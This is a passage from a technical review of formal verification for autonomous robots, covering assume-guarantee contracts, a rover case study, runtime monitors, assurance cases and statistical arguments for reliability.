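The second technical cause is the difficulty of translating models between tools. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that models often work in only one tool, and the 63 papers they surveyed used eight named model checkers, not counting those that check programs directly. Translating directly between every pair of n tools, in both directions, takes n(n − 1) translators, so four tools need 12 and ten need 90. With a common language, each tool would need only one translator into that language and one out of it. That makes 2n in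 total, or 8 for four tools and 20 for ten. But the language would have to express everything the tools need to exchange, and every translator would need updating for new versions of its tool.

Models also need updating when the robot changes. If engineers alter the rule for returning to the charger, a team with three models of that decision has to change all three and repeat the analyses. Eight of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees complained that proofs are unstable, and one described random proofs breaking after a slight change to a definition. With several tools, a broken proof can also invalidate results elsewhere that relied on it.

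Some of this difficulty comes from business decisions. Gleirscher and colleagues note that owners of proprietary tools may have an interest in hiding the exact meaning of their models. Without that information, an outside developer can copy a model's boxes and arrows into another tool but cannot show that the copy behaves the same way.

The third technical cause is that the methods produce different kinds of results. Engineers cannot add up a proof, a success rate and a monitor's verdict without further assumptions about how they relate. Gleirscher and colleagues quote researchers who admitted in 1993 that they did not know how to combine assurance from formal methods with measurements from other techniques. This makes it hard for a project manager to say how much safer a robot becomes when the team adds a second method.

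### People and incentives

Expertise is scarce partly because the methods require different skills. Someone using a model checker has to simplify the system until its states fit in memory, while someone using a proof tool has to find invariants. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues recruited, 11 used both automatic and interactive proof tools, but only seven used model checking or any other formal technique. Because the researchers recruited for experience with proof, these figures don't measure how common using several methods is in general, but they do show that experts in one method often do not use the others. A team may therefore need a specialist for each tool, plus someone who understands how the results connect.

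AI could ease this shortage. Eight of the 29 interviewees looked to it for help writing specifications and proofs, though engineers would still have to judge whether each tool is being used to answer the right question.

Research tools are neglected mainly because of incentives. A toolchain works only if all its tools work, so it is more fragile than any one of them. Suppose each of four research prototypes has an 80 per cent chance of still running in five years. If their failures are independent, the chain has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

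Researchers gain little from preventing this. In the 2020 survey, 60.8 per cent of the experts agreed that academics in the field care too much about novelty and not enough about consolidating results. In their comments, experts repeatedly attributed this to universities rewarding publications and funders rarely paying for maintenance. The experts were divided over who should do the work. About 36 per cent wanted public research to stop at prototypes and leave professional tools to industry, while about 39 per cent wanted academics to build usable tools because the market is too small for most companies.

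Connecting tools attracts even less support. The 2013 aerospace survey found that most research money went into handling larger or different problems, and that integration between formal tools was not being funded. By 2020 integration had some backing but was still not a priority. When Garavel and colleagues asked which academic policies would help industry most, 35.4 per cent of the experts chose shared platforms for tools from different institutions, while 78.5 per cent chose more joint projects with industry.

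The separation of research communities also discourages combinations. Several experts in the 2020 survey observed that good research groups tend to work on one tool for decades, which produces solid tools. It also gives a group more reason to improve its own tool than to connect it to a rival's. Luckcuck and colleagues found too little open sharing of models, code and realistic case studies that are not tailored to one notation, so it is hard for one group to try its method on another group's robot. In the 2020 survey, 28.5 per cent of experts saw the number of methods and the lack of independent comparisons as an obstacle to adoption. These are signs of separation, but no survey directly measured how much it reduces the use of combinations.

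Finally, developers may get no credit for the extra work. If a certifier demands the same tests whether or not a team supplies a proof, the proof adds expense, and a second formal method adds more. This concern appears in both the 2013 and 2020 surveys. It cannot explain every case, because only 24 per cent of the systems in Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues' survey went through certification.

### The case against combining

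Combinations may also be rare because they are often not worth the effort. Most teams have limited time, and they could spend it on more testing, better sensors or a simpler design instead of a second formal method. In the 2025 interviews, 22 of the 29 people named the software's criticality as a key criterion for deciding when proof is useful. Brugger and colleagues advise concentrating proof on the most critical components and using other techniques elsewhere.

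Many practitioners already combine methods in this more modest way, which doesn't require making two formal notations agree. Thirteen of the 29 interviewees advocated or had used proof alongside methods such as testing or static analysis, which examines code without running it. Of the experts surveyed in 2020, 77.7 per cent thought formal methods were likely to be useful for generating test cases, a larger share than for any other use.

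Ordinary methods can also be very effective together. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate by the software researchers Capers Jones and Olivier Bonsignour that structured inspections, static analysis and testing can remove up to 99 per cent of defects. This is a best case for software in general, and we can infer little from it about robots in unfamiliar surroundings, but it sets a high standard for any additional method.

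A company can also build its process around one formal method. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) includes an account from ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns on computer chips. ASML uses model checking to verify the specified behaviour of its machines, then generates code from the same models. This addresses the gap between model and program without a second verification method, although ASML still has to trust the code generator.

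Another objection is that every added tool enlarges the trusted base. If each tool has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving something and a safety claim depends on four such results, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 4 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039), not counting errors in the translators. Proofs can contain mistakes, but it is unclear how often they do. The highest figure that Gleirscher and colleagues mention, that up to 100 per cent of proofs are faulty, rests on an anecdote.

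This objection is strongest when one tool could have done the whole job. When the tools cover different components, using only one would often leave three of the four without a proof, which may be riskier than trusting three more tools. When two tools check the same claim, adding the second can reduce the risk. If each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving the claim and they fail independently, the chance that both do so is 0.01 per cent. In practice they are rarely fully independent, since two tools given the same wrong requirement can both approve a faulty design.

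One formal method plus testing is therefore a sensible default when the method can express the most important requirements and testing can cover the rest. A second formal method is easier to justify when the first cannot express a critical requirement, or depends on a critical assumption that testing cannot check well enough. For example, a model checker that cannot represent continuous motion cannot establish a braking distance.

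An experiment could test whether the extra method is worth adding. For a credible comparison, Jones and Bonsignour recommend 20 similar projects, ten that use the method under study and ten that do not. Gleirscher and colleagues report that comparative studies are rare even for formal methods in general. Arranging 20 similar robot projects would also be expensive.

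## How can results from different methods be joined by logic?

The Curiosity team verified four parts of its rover but did not connect the results. Luckcuck and colleagues have developed a way to connect such results, using a small calculus of rules for deriving a system's properties from the contracts of its parts. They revised the work in August 2026.

### Rules for chains, branches and merges

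The calculus uses the form of contract from the first section, shortened here to

A(input) ⇒ F B(output)

with B for the guarantee because G already stands for "always". A node takes one item at a time from its stream of inputs and adds its results to its stream of outputs. Engineers write A and B in first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists".

The table gives the three basic rules, with subscripts to number the nodes. Each rule extends to any fixed number of nodes, and a fourth rule, for loops, combines these three.

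| Layout | What engineers must prove about the links | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: node 1 feeds node 2 | B₁ ⇒ A₂ | A₁ ⇒ F B₂ |
| Branch: node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3 | B₁ ⇒ A₂ and B₁ ⇒ A₃ | A₁ ⇒ (F B₂ ∧ F B₃) |
| Merge: nodes 1 and 2 feed node 3 | (B₁ ∧ B₂) ⇒ A₃ | (A₁ ∧ A₂) ⇒ F B₃ |

For example, suppose a rover has three components in a chain:

- The localiser guarantees a position error of at most 0.3 metres.
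- The planner assumes an error of at most 0.5 metres and guarantees a route at least 0.8 metres from every obstacle.
- The controller assumes a clearance of at least 0.6 metres and guarantees a drive without contact.

Any error up to 0.3 metres is below 0.5, and any clearance of at least 0.8 metres is above 0.6, so both links hold. By the chain rule, if the localiser's assumption is true, the rover eventually completes a drive without contact.

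Now suppose the localiser can guarantee only that its error stays within 0.6 metres. The error could be 0.55 metres, which the planner's assumption excludes, so the first link fails and the rule no longer applies. Yet a team that tested each component only against its own contract would find no fault. The localiser stays within 0.6 metres. When the error exceeds 0.5 metres, the planner's contract allows any route, and if that route passes too close to an obstacle, the controller guarantees nothing.

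The rover may still avoid every obstacle even though the chain is broken. Perhaps the planner keeps its routes 1.3 metres from obstacles on its map, which leaves 0.8 metres of real clearance when the position is wrong by 0.5. An error of 0.6 metres would still leave 0.7, which is enough for the controller. The planner's engineers could then prove a second contract, with an assumption of 0.6 metres and a guarantee of 0.7, and the chain would hold again. They would have to look inside the planner to learn this, because the original contract doesn't state the 1.3-metre margin.

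The rule also depends on "clearance" meaning the same thing in both contracts. If the planner measured its 0.8 metres on the map, an error of 0.3 metres could reduce the real clearance to 0.5 metres, less than the controller assumes. Comparing the numbers in the two contracts would not reveal this problem.

### The nuclear-store rover

Luckcuck and colleagues applied the calculus to a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle that inspects 12 waypoints in a store for nuclear waste. They gave it four requirements:

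1. The rover should inspect each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high ("red").
2. It needs to inspect each waypoint only once.
3. If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, it should abandon the mission and return to the entrance.
4. Eventually, either it has inspected every waypoint or the mission has ended in failure because of high radiation.

ROS can draw a graph of a robot's nodes automatically, but the graph is often too large to reason about. The team merged related nodes from well-tested libraries and added the decision-making agent, which runs outside ROS. The resulting graph had four nodes.

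| Node | Assumes | Guarantees | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Nothing | Exactly one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | Exactly one estimated position | Reports arrival at a point exactly when the agent has ordered a move there and the estimated position is there | 47 simulated drives |
| Radiation Sensor | The reading r is not negative | After an order to inspect a waypoint, marks it as inspected and reports green (r below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 and above) | Proof by hand |
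| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | Inspects an uninspected waypoint, moves on if the status is green, and returns to the entrance if it is orange or red or no waypoint is left | Model checking with AJPF |

The agent receives data from both Navigation and the Radiation Sensor, so the merge rule applies. The link to prove is that their guarantees imply the agent's assumption, that the status is one of three colours. This is true because the sensor node's output cannot take any other value. The rule then gives

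(exactly one estimated position ∧ r ≥ 0) ⇒ F (the agent's guarantee)

Localisation guarantees exactly one estimated position, so adding it with the chain rule leaves r ≥ 0 as the only condition.

This conclusion is weaker than the requirements because it concerns only the agent's orders, and no contract guarantees that the rover carries them out. Navigation guarantees that it will report an arrival correctly, but not that the rover will ever arrive. A rover with jammed wheels could satisfy all four contracts without reaching waypoint 1, which would violate the fourth requirement. After a failed move, the agent's program only logs the failure.

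To derive the fourth requirement, the team would need a stronger contract for Navigation, such as "after an order to move to a waypoint, the rover eventually reaches it". The contracts would then form a repeating chain, in which the rover arrives at waypoint i, inspects it, gets a green reading and sets off for waypoint i + 1. The mission would finish after at most 12 rounds and a drive to the entrance.

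The contracts also conflict with the first requirement. That requirement lets the rover stop inspecting only when the reading is red, but the agent also turns back when it is orange. An orange reading at waypoint 5 would send the rover home with seven waypoints uninspected. The calculus cannot detect this conflict because the requirements are written in English and are not used in the derivation.

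### From the contracts to the tools and monitors

The team used the contracts to decide what to check in each node, but had no formal link between the contracts and the verification tools. This was a risk for the agent's second guarantee, because the AJPF version referred to the agent's "inspect" action, which does not name a waypoint. An agent that skipped waypoint 4 could therefore have satisfied the formula for waypoint 4 by inspecting waypoint 5. The team noticed this and also checked a formula about which waypoints the agent believed it had inspected.

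The full published proofs for the Radiation Sensor contain another mismatch, using thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of the contract's 120 and 250. The reasoning holds for either pair, so this slip is harmless, but the workflow has no step that would catch a harmful one.

The evidence for Navigation is less convincing. In the 47 simulated drives, the rover stopped between 8 and 43 centimetres from its goal, with an average of 21.4. The team considered the contract met because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each of two directions. That allows at most about 35 centimetres diagonally (25 × √2), so at least one drive exceeded that limit. It is unclear how many others did, because the reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres is impossible for results this spread out.

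Monitors provide a second check while the rover is running. The team wrote the contracts in the ROS Contract Language, a plain-text notation that also lists the ROS topic behind each input and output. Their tool Vanda reads these files and generates a ROSMonitoring monitor for each contract. For example, it turns the guarantee

at(i) ∧ ¬inspected(i) ⇒ command = inspect(i)

into the equivalent check

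¬at(i) ∨ inspected(i) ∨ command = inspect(i)

and the monitor applies this check to every message. The check contains no "eventually", so, read literally, it would reject a correct order that came one message late.

The agent did not originally publish its beliefs, so the team had to add messages reporting them before a monitor could check its decisions. Over 30 runs, the monitors added almost no time to the rover's tour.

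Vanda generates checks only for guarantees. This saves work when one node's guarantee already covers the next node's assumption, but it leaves assumptions about the outside world unchecked. A faulty detector that returned negative readings would break the Radiation Sensor's assumption, and the sensor node could then report any colour without violating its guarantee.

The contracts also make it easier to replace a node. The team wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny and proved that it met the same contract, with an extra rule that the agent gives no orders until the wheels are ready. The derivation for the whole rover did not have to change, although someone would still have to rewrite the Dafny agent by hand as a ROS node.

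It is less clear how many robots the approach suits. Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 earlier verification studies and judged that the approach would apply to 20. Another 20 concerned swarms and similar systems with an unspecified number of components, which the rules cannot describe.

### What the rules take for granted

The chain rule requires each contract to hold at all times. Suppose the localiser receives good data at noon and publishes a good position at 12:03. The planner's contract must then hold at 12:03, so a proof that covers only noon is not enough. The full form of the contract is G(A ⇒ F B). A planner that works after start-up but freezes an hour later does not meet it. Luckcuck and colleagues leave out the G, so readers have to infer it from the description of a node that processes one item after another.

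The merge rule relies on each output staying true once it becomes true. Without this, "eventually a" and "eventually b" do not imply "eventually both". If a is true only in even-numbered seconds and b only in odd-numbered ones, each is true repeatedly, but they are never true together. If a instead holds from second 2 onwards and b from second 5, both hold from second 5. Luckcuck and colleagues state this persistence assumption and leave it to users to ensure that it is met.

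A node can superficially meet the assumption by storing the last message it received, but that message may no longer be true. If the rover is moving at 0.5 metres per second, a position estimate that was wrong by 0.3 metres when the localiser made it can be wrong by 0.6 metres when the planner reads it 0.6 seconds later. That error is large enough to break the chain in the earlier example.

The lack of a deadline also matters, because "eventually" is true whether the planner takes a second or a year. Engineers can replace it with "within d seconds". The deadlines then add up along a chain, and a merge has to wait for its slowest input. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests contracts with timed assumptions and guarantees, including guarantees that hold only with some probability. Luckcuck and colleagues leave real-time limits for later in development.

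They also assume that a node consumes one item at a time and produces at most one in return. A camera that sends a burst of images would need either an extra step to combine them or several smaller contracts.

Finally, the team applies the rules by hand, so errors can get through. The agent's third guarantee should send the rover home when the radiation is dangerous or no waypoint is left. But the formula covers every natural number i, instead of only the number of the rover's current waypoint. Because there is no waypoint 13, the condition "there is no waypoint i + 1" is true for i = 12 wherever the rover is. Read literally, the formula always requires the rover to go home. At an uninspected waypoint, the second guarantee requires an inspection instead, so no agent can satisfy both.

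The formulas the team gave AJPF do not contain this error, so it does not affect the model-checking results. But a contradiction implies every statement, so a contradictory guarantee would satisfy the assumption of any node connected to it. An automatic prover could detect such a contradiction, and the team plans to use one.

### Circular dependence

Luckcuck and colleagues exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows why such circles are only sometimes safe. In its example, two variables, c and d, start at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

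Suppose two programs each repeatedly copy the other's variable into their own, and both variables start at 0. Each program guarantees that its own variable is always 0, assuming that the other variable is always 0. Together, these contracts show that both variables stay at 0, because the first program to change its variable would have to break its guarantee while its assumption was still true. This reasoning fails if "is always 0" is replaced with "is eventually 1" in both contracts. Each program still meets its contract, because it would copy the 1 if the other variable became 1, but together they copy zeros for ever and neither variable becomes 1.

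The same thing can happen to two rovers at a narrow doorway. If each rover's contract guarantees that it will eventually drive through provided that the other eventually does, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. A rule that lets the first rover go without waiting for the second removes the circular dependency, because only the second rover then depends on the other.

The difference is that a safety property breaks at a particular moment, so engineers can reason step by step. If both guarantees hold at the start, and holding up to one step ensures that they hold at the next, they always hold. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts of this kind, in which a component may assume A at every step and must guarantee B at every step. This argument doesn't work for an "eventually" property, because there is no particular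 moment at which it breaks. Every guarantee in Luckcuck and colleagues' calculus is an "eventually" property, so they have good reason to exclude circular reasoning.

Data can still travel in a circle. The nuclear-store agent sends orders to Navigation and the Radiation Sensor, and both send reports back. The derivation avoids circular reasoning because neither node's assumption is about the agent's orders.

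Special rules exist for robots whose goals depend on each other. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) cites Stark's rule for liveness properties without circular dependencies and McMillan's rule for circular ones. The paper's method constructs specifications in which one component's goals can depend on another's, but not circularly.

### Contract tools

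Several tools automate the work that Luckcuck and colleagues do by hand. AGREE, the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, adds contracts to an AADL model of a system. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2012), in *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, describe the approach behind it, which they developed for aircraft. In an example from Whalen (2012), two flight guidance systems feed an autopilot, and the tool works out four things to prove from the flow of data:

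- The assumptions about the whole system imply the left guidance system's assumptions.
- They also imply the right guidance system's assumptions.
- Together with both guidance systems' guarantees, they imply the autopilot's assumptions.
- Together with all three components' guarantees, they imply the guarantee for the whole system.

If the data flows in a circle, the user has to choose where to break it.

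In the last of these steps, the engineers must state the system's guarantee in advance, whereas the calculus derives whatever follows from the contracts. Luckcuck and colleagues compared the two approaches on the inspection rover from the earlier study, in which Bourbouh and colleagues had stated the system requirements in advance and used a different tool, CoCoSim. CoCoSim verified that the rover never runs out of battery, while the calculus showed only that it recharges fully when required. Deriving properties may reveal unexpected behaviour, but stating them first is better for checking known requirements.

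Luckcuck and colleagues note that AGREE does not explicitly support a mixture of verification methods, but Cofer and colleagues allow engineers to verify a component's guarantee by formal or traditional means. A greater obstacle for ROS robots is that AGREE's models advance in steps shared by all components, while ROS nodes run at their own pace. Cofer and colleagues used a design pattern that makes separate computers behave as if they were in step, but it requires strict limits on how long messages take. AGREE is still in development, and Collins Aerospace (2025) has presented an AI assistant for it.

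OCRA also uses temporal logic to check whether the contracts of the parts imply a contract for the whole. In its underlying theory, a component's assumption is a requirement on its surroundings. So the design is wrong if the localiser's error can exceed what the planner assumes, even though the planner's contract still holds as an implication.

*Pacti* (2023) introduced a tool of the same name that checks existing contracts and calculates new ones. The tool can combine the contracts of connected components into one for the whole system. It then removes the internal variables (*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2025). For the three-part chain, this would remove the position error and the clearance, leaving only the chain's inputs and outputs.

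*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes another operation, the quotient, which finds the contract of a missing component. Suppose a team has the weaker localiser (0.6 metres) and the controller (0.6 metres) but no planner. The quotient would, in essence, require a planner that tolerates errors of up to 0.6 metres and leaves a clearance of at least 0.6 metres. The team would know what to build or buy before writing any code.

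Pacti's contracts consist of linear inequalities, which suit distances, energy and time but cannot express "for every waypoint" or "eventually". First-order logic can express much more, but computers cannot always decide whether one formula implies another. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) aims for a middle ground by developing operations for contracts that combine starting conditions, conditions that always hold, and goals that a component must reach again and again.

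### Translation and proof certificates

Engineers can also translate one tool's model into another tool's language instead of joining results through contracts. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) describes Beg's earlier project, which translated Circus into CSP. Circus adds variables and other data to CSP's processes, and the translation allowed the tool FDR to check Circus models. The translation had to preserve the events that an observer would see, which was difficult for complex combinations of actions. The first version, written in a conventional programming style, was so awkward that Beg rewrote the translation rules in Haskell, a functional language closer to mathematics.

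Like an abstraction in model checking, a translation is safe for proving a property if every run of the original model has a counterpart in the new one. If the translation leaves out a run, such as one in which a full buffer discards a stop command, a faulty robot can pass the second tool's checks. Some translators avoid this problem by supporting only some of a language's features. Cofer and colleagues, for example, translated between AADL and SysML, a more general design language, but only for features the two languages share.

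Tools can also exchange evidence. A proof certificate is a record of a result that a small, independent program can check. For an "always" property, an invariant can serve as the certificate. The checker only has to confirm that it is an invariant and that it rules out a violation. A model checker might take hours to find the invariant for the rover's battery, and a proof tool could then confirm it without repeating the search.

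With certificates, the model checker no longer has to be trusted, although the certificate checker and the model still do. However, every tool has to produce certificates in a format that the certificate checker can read, and the certificates for a large system can be enormous. Certificates also don't connect results about different models, so they would not have joined the Curiosity team's four results.

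### Common mathematical foundations

A more ambitious approach is to give all the notations a shared meaning, so that a formula from one tool can appear in a proof with a formula from another. Unifying Theories of Programming, which the computer scientists Tony Hoare and He Jifeng introduced, describes every program as a relation between what an observer can see before and after it runs. A prime marks the later value. A contract becomes

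(ok ∧ A) ⇒ (ok′ ∧ B)

which means that if the program starts properly and A is true, it finishes properly and B is true.

The same formula can refer to both variables and events, which earlier sections described as a barrier between tools. Suppose each move uses one unit of the rover's charge. Then

charge′ = charge − (number of new move events)

connects a state-based model of the battery with an event-based model of the messages. If a CSP model checker shows that the rover makes at most 12 moves between recharges, and a proof about the battery shows that it starts with at least 15 units, it always has at least 3 left. Someone still has to write the connecting formula and test it against the real battery.

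Beg and colleagues list several practical uses of the framework. The proof assistant Isabelle has a version of it, several notations for robot software are based on it, and engineers have used it in verifying RTEMS, a real-time operating system.

Institution theory is more general, because it relates whole logics to one another. An institution describes a logic by its vocabulary, its sentences, the models that the sentences are about, and the rule for when a sentence is true in a model. Renaming "battery" to "charge" in both a sentence and its model must not change whether the sentence is true. A translation from one logic to another maps sentences of the first to sentences of the second, and models of the second back to models of the first. Similarly, a translated sentence must be true in a model of the second logic exactly when the original is true in the corresponding model of the first.

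This preserves more than an ordinary translator does, because a proof covers every sentence in the language. However, each new logic requires a great deal of expert work. Reynolds used the proof assistant Rocq to reduce that work in a 2023 thesis that Beg and colleagues cite, encoding first-order logic, Event-B and their combination with temporal logic. Such a combination could provide a machine-checked basis for the calculus, which also mixes first-order logic with temporal operators. Beg and colleagues propose using both theories to keep AI-generated specifications consistent across tools, but their paper sets out a research plan and does not test it on a robot.

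Contracts are the most practical starting point for a team with an existing ROS robot, because they can describe Vision or Navigation without a complete formal model of either. But the rules treat a contract as true, and 47 simulated drives do not establish that. According to *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), it is an open question whether methods for testing ordinary properties can be soundly extended to contracts.

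## How can proofs, tests and monitoring be weighed together?

Contracts connect results only if each contract is true, and the evidence for that differs between components. Suppose a team claims that its rover will not run out of battery while it inspects a store. The team has proved that a model of the rover keeps its charge above zero, simulated a thousand tours without a flat battery, and monitored the real rover for a month without an alarm. The proof applies only to the model, the simulations cover only a sample of tours, and the monitoring covers only one rover in one building.

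Proofs, tests and monitoring produce results with no common unit, so a team cannot add them up. It can explain in an assurance case how each result supports the claim, or assign probabilities to the results and calculate with those.

### NASA's inspection rover

Bourbouh and colleagues used an assurance case as the meeting point for several tools, instead of translating one tool's models into another's language.

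The team began with hazards. Using AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for building assurance cases, they worked out how the rover's functions could fail and what would follow, and logged 25 hazards. AdvoCATE then drew a "bow tie" diagram for each one, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers add barriers on either side, which prevent the hazard or limit the harm. Against a flat battery, the team planned three measures:

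- They would formally analyse the navigation system and the battery controller.
- They would fix the charger's position in advance, so that the rover could always estimate whether it had enough charge to get there.
- If the battery drained faster than assumed, the rover would abandon the inspection and return to the charger.

This analysis led the team to change the design, for example by adding a component that checks that the starting position, the charger, the obstacles and the hot cells are all in different places. The team also wrote 28 requirements and restated them in FRET's restricted English. These were the three for the whole rover and more detailed ones for its components.

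CoCoSim translated the rover's block diagram and the components' contracts into input for the model checker Kind2, which tried to derive the three main requirements from the contracts. Kind2 verified the battery requirement in under 20 seconds because it involved only two components. The requirement to visit every reachable hot cell took minutes on a 3 by 3 grid and hours on a 4 by 4 grid, and on larger grids Kind2 had not finished after several days. The team could not check the collision requirement for the whole rover because they had no CoCoSim model of Vision.

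For the planner, they used Event-B to prove that no plan passes through a known obstacle and that the rover chooses the shortest plan available. These proofs support the other two requirements but don't fully establish them. The requirement to visit every hot cell still had no proof for larger grids, and a rover following a plan that avoids every known obstacle can still hit one that Vision missed. Luckcuck and colleagues, some of whom worked on the rover, later acknowledged that simplifying the planner for Event-B may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

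### From a hazard to its evidence

One branch of the assurance case starts from the hazard of the rover running out of battery. It divides into two arguments, one about the causes of the hazard and one about the requirement that the rover shall not run out of battery. The second argument includes the claim that CoCoSim verified the requirement. The team broke this claim into four parts because they did not treat Kind2's answer of "valid" as enough.

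| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The formal requirement means what the English one means | Manual review, plus automated checks of FRET's output |
| CoCoSim's results can be trusted | An argument that its translations and the tools it relies on are correct |
| Every tool has the same design | Automated checks where they existed, manual review elsewhere |
| The result for this requirement is valid | Kind2's result, with the component properties and assumptions it depends on |

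Much of this evidence consists of people comparing documents, and the first row shows how easily they could miss something. The English version of one detailed requirement is that the rover shall select the charger "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". A reader could take this to cover the whole time the flag is on, but the formal version applies only at the moment it turns on. A rover that selected the charger and then selected something else one step later would satisfy the formula.

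The branch also has places for tests and monitoring. Bourbouh and colleagues say that everything depends on the rover knowing its own position, which they could not verify formally and which needs physical tests. They suggest generating monitors from the formal requirements, such as one that watches for unexpectedly fast battery drain. They call the case an interim version because they had not built a complete rover. The case shows where each kind of evidence would go, but most of the evidence it contains is formal.

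The assurance and formal methods experts had to work together intensively to combine the results and uncover the assumptions hidden in each tool. The team describes this work as largely ad hoc. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar structure for an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle, whose developers combined bow-tie diagrams and a structured argument with simulation, formal verification and runtime monitoring.

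### How many tests does a claim need?

An assurance case explains why evidence is relevant, but it does not by itself show how much confidence the evidence justifies. For tests, a simple calculation gives part of the answer. Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 10,000 trials on average, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is 0.9999ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when

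n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

so a team needs about 30,000 failure-free trials to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. A useful approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate. If the team plans in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs about 47,400 trials.

By this standard, the thousand simulated tours support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A month of round-the-clock monitoring, or 720 hours, supports a rate below about one failure in 240 hours. Completing 30,000 runs at the speed of the table-leg simulations would take one laptop 24 days.

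Stricter targets soon become impossible to confirm by testing. For the most critical aircraft functions, the target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, but a fleet of 100 aircraft flies only about 10 million hours in its working life.

The trials must also resemble real use and be independent. If the team runs its 30,000 tours on the same 30 floor plans, the results are weak evidence of performance in the next building. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address one form of dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run has just failed.

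*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also distinguishes two meanings of "95 per cent confidence". In the calculation above, it means that a system worse than the claim would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. In Bayesian statistics, it means that an assessor who has considered all the evidence gives the claim a probability of 95 per cent. The Bayesian version is harder to justify because the assessor needs an opinion of how likely the claim is before seeing the evidence, but it allows a proof and a set of tests to contribute to the same probability.

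### Letting a proof reduce the testing

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious form of this reasoning. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

Suppose that a proof and a good development record make an assessor 90 per cent sure that a program almost never fails. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent belongs to a program that fails just over once in 10,000 trials, because that is the unacceptable program that tests are least likely to expose. The odds in favour of the good program start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Testing has to continue until the bad program would have only a 9 in 19 chance of a clean record, which takes about 7,500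 trials. The same calculation for other starting opinions gives:

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who already has 95 per cent confidence in the program needs no tests at all. An assessor who overrates a proof could therefore skip the tests that would have exposed its weakness. Salako and Muhammad advise repeating the calculation with every starting value that assessors could reasonably defend.

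They also show that a single failure can permanently reduce confidence in a system. Their example is a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Suppose an assessor has reached 95 per cent confidence in the monitor, and it then fails once. If the log does not record the type of failure, a finite number of further successes restores that confidence. If the log does record it, an assessor with the same starting beliefs may never regain confidence, because those beliefs allow for a good monitor that never makes this type of mistake, and the failure rules that monitor out. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence beforehand that even a good monitor would occasionally make both types of mistake.

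A less detailed log can make software look better than it should. But detailed logs are difficult to produce. If a car brakes and no collision follows, engineers have to work out what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

A proof can also be about a second component that backs up the first. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that this code was faultless, so the channel was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its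 design has no faults.

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates can underestimate how often both fail together, because some demands are harder than others. If 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10 per cent of the hard ones and never on the rest, each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). That is 100 times the rate of 1 in a million that multiplying the two channels' rates would give.

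Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the backup. Instead of how often it fails, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Call the main channel A and the backup B. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would shut the reactor down.
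2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

The chance of system failure is therefore at most pA × pB, where pA is A's failure rate and pB is the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the limit is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Statistical testing can support the estimate of pA, and proof and analysis can support the estimate of pB.

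This argument requires A's failure on a random demand to be independent of B's being imperfect, given the true values of pA and pB. The two channels do not have to fail independently, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

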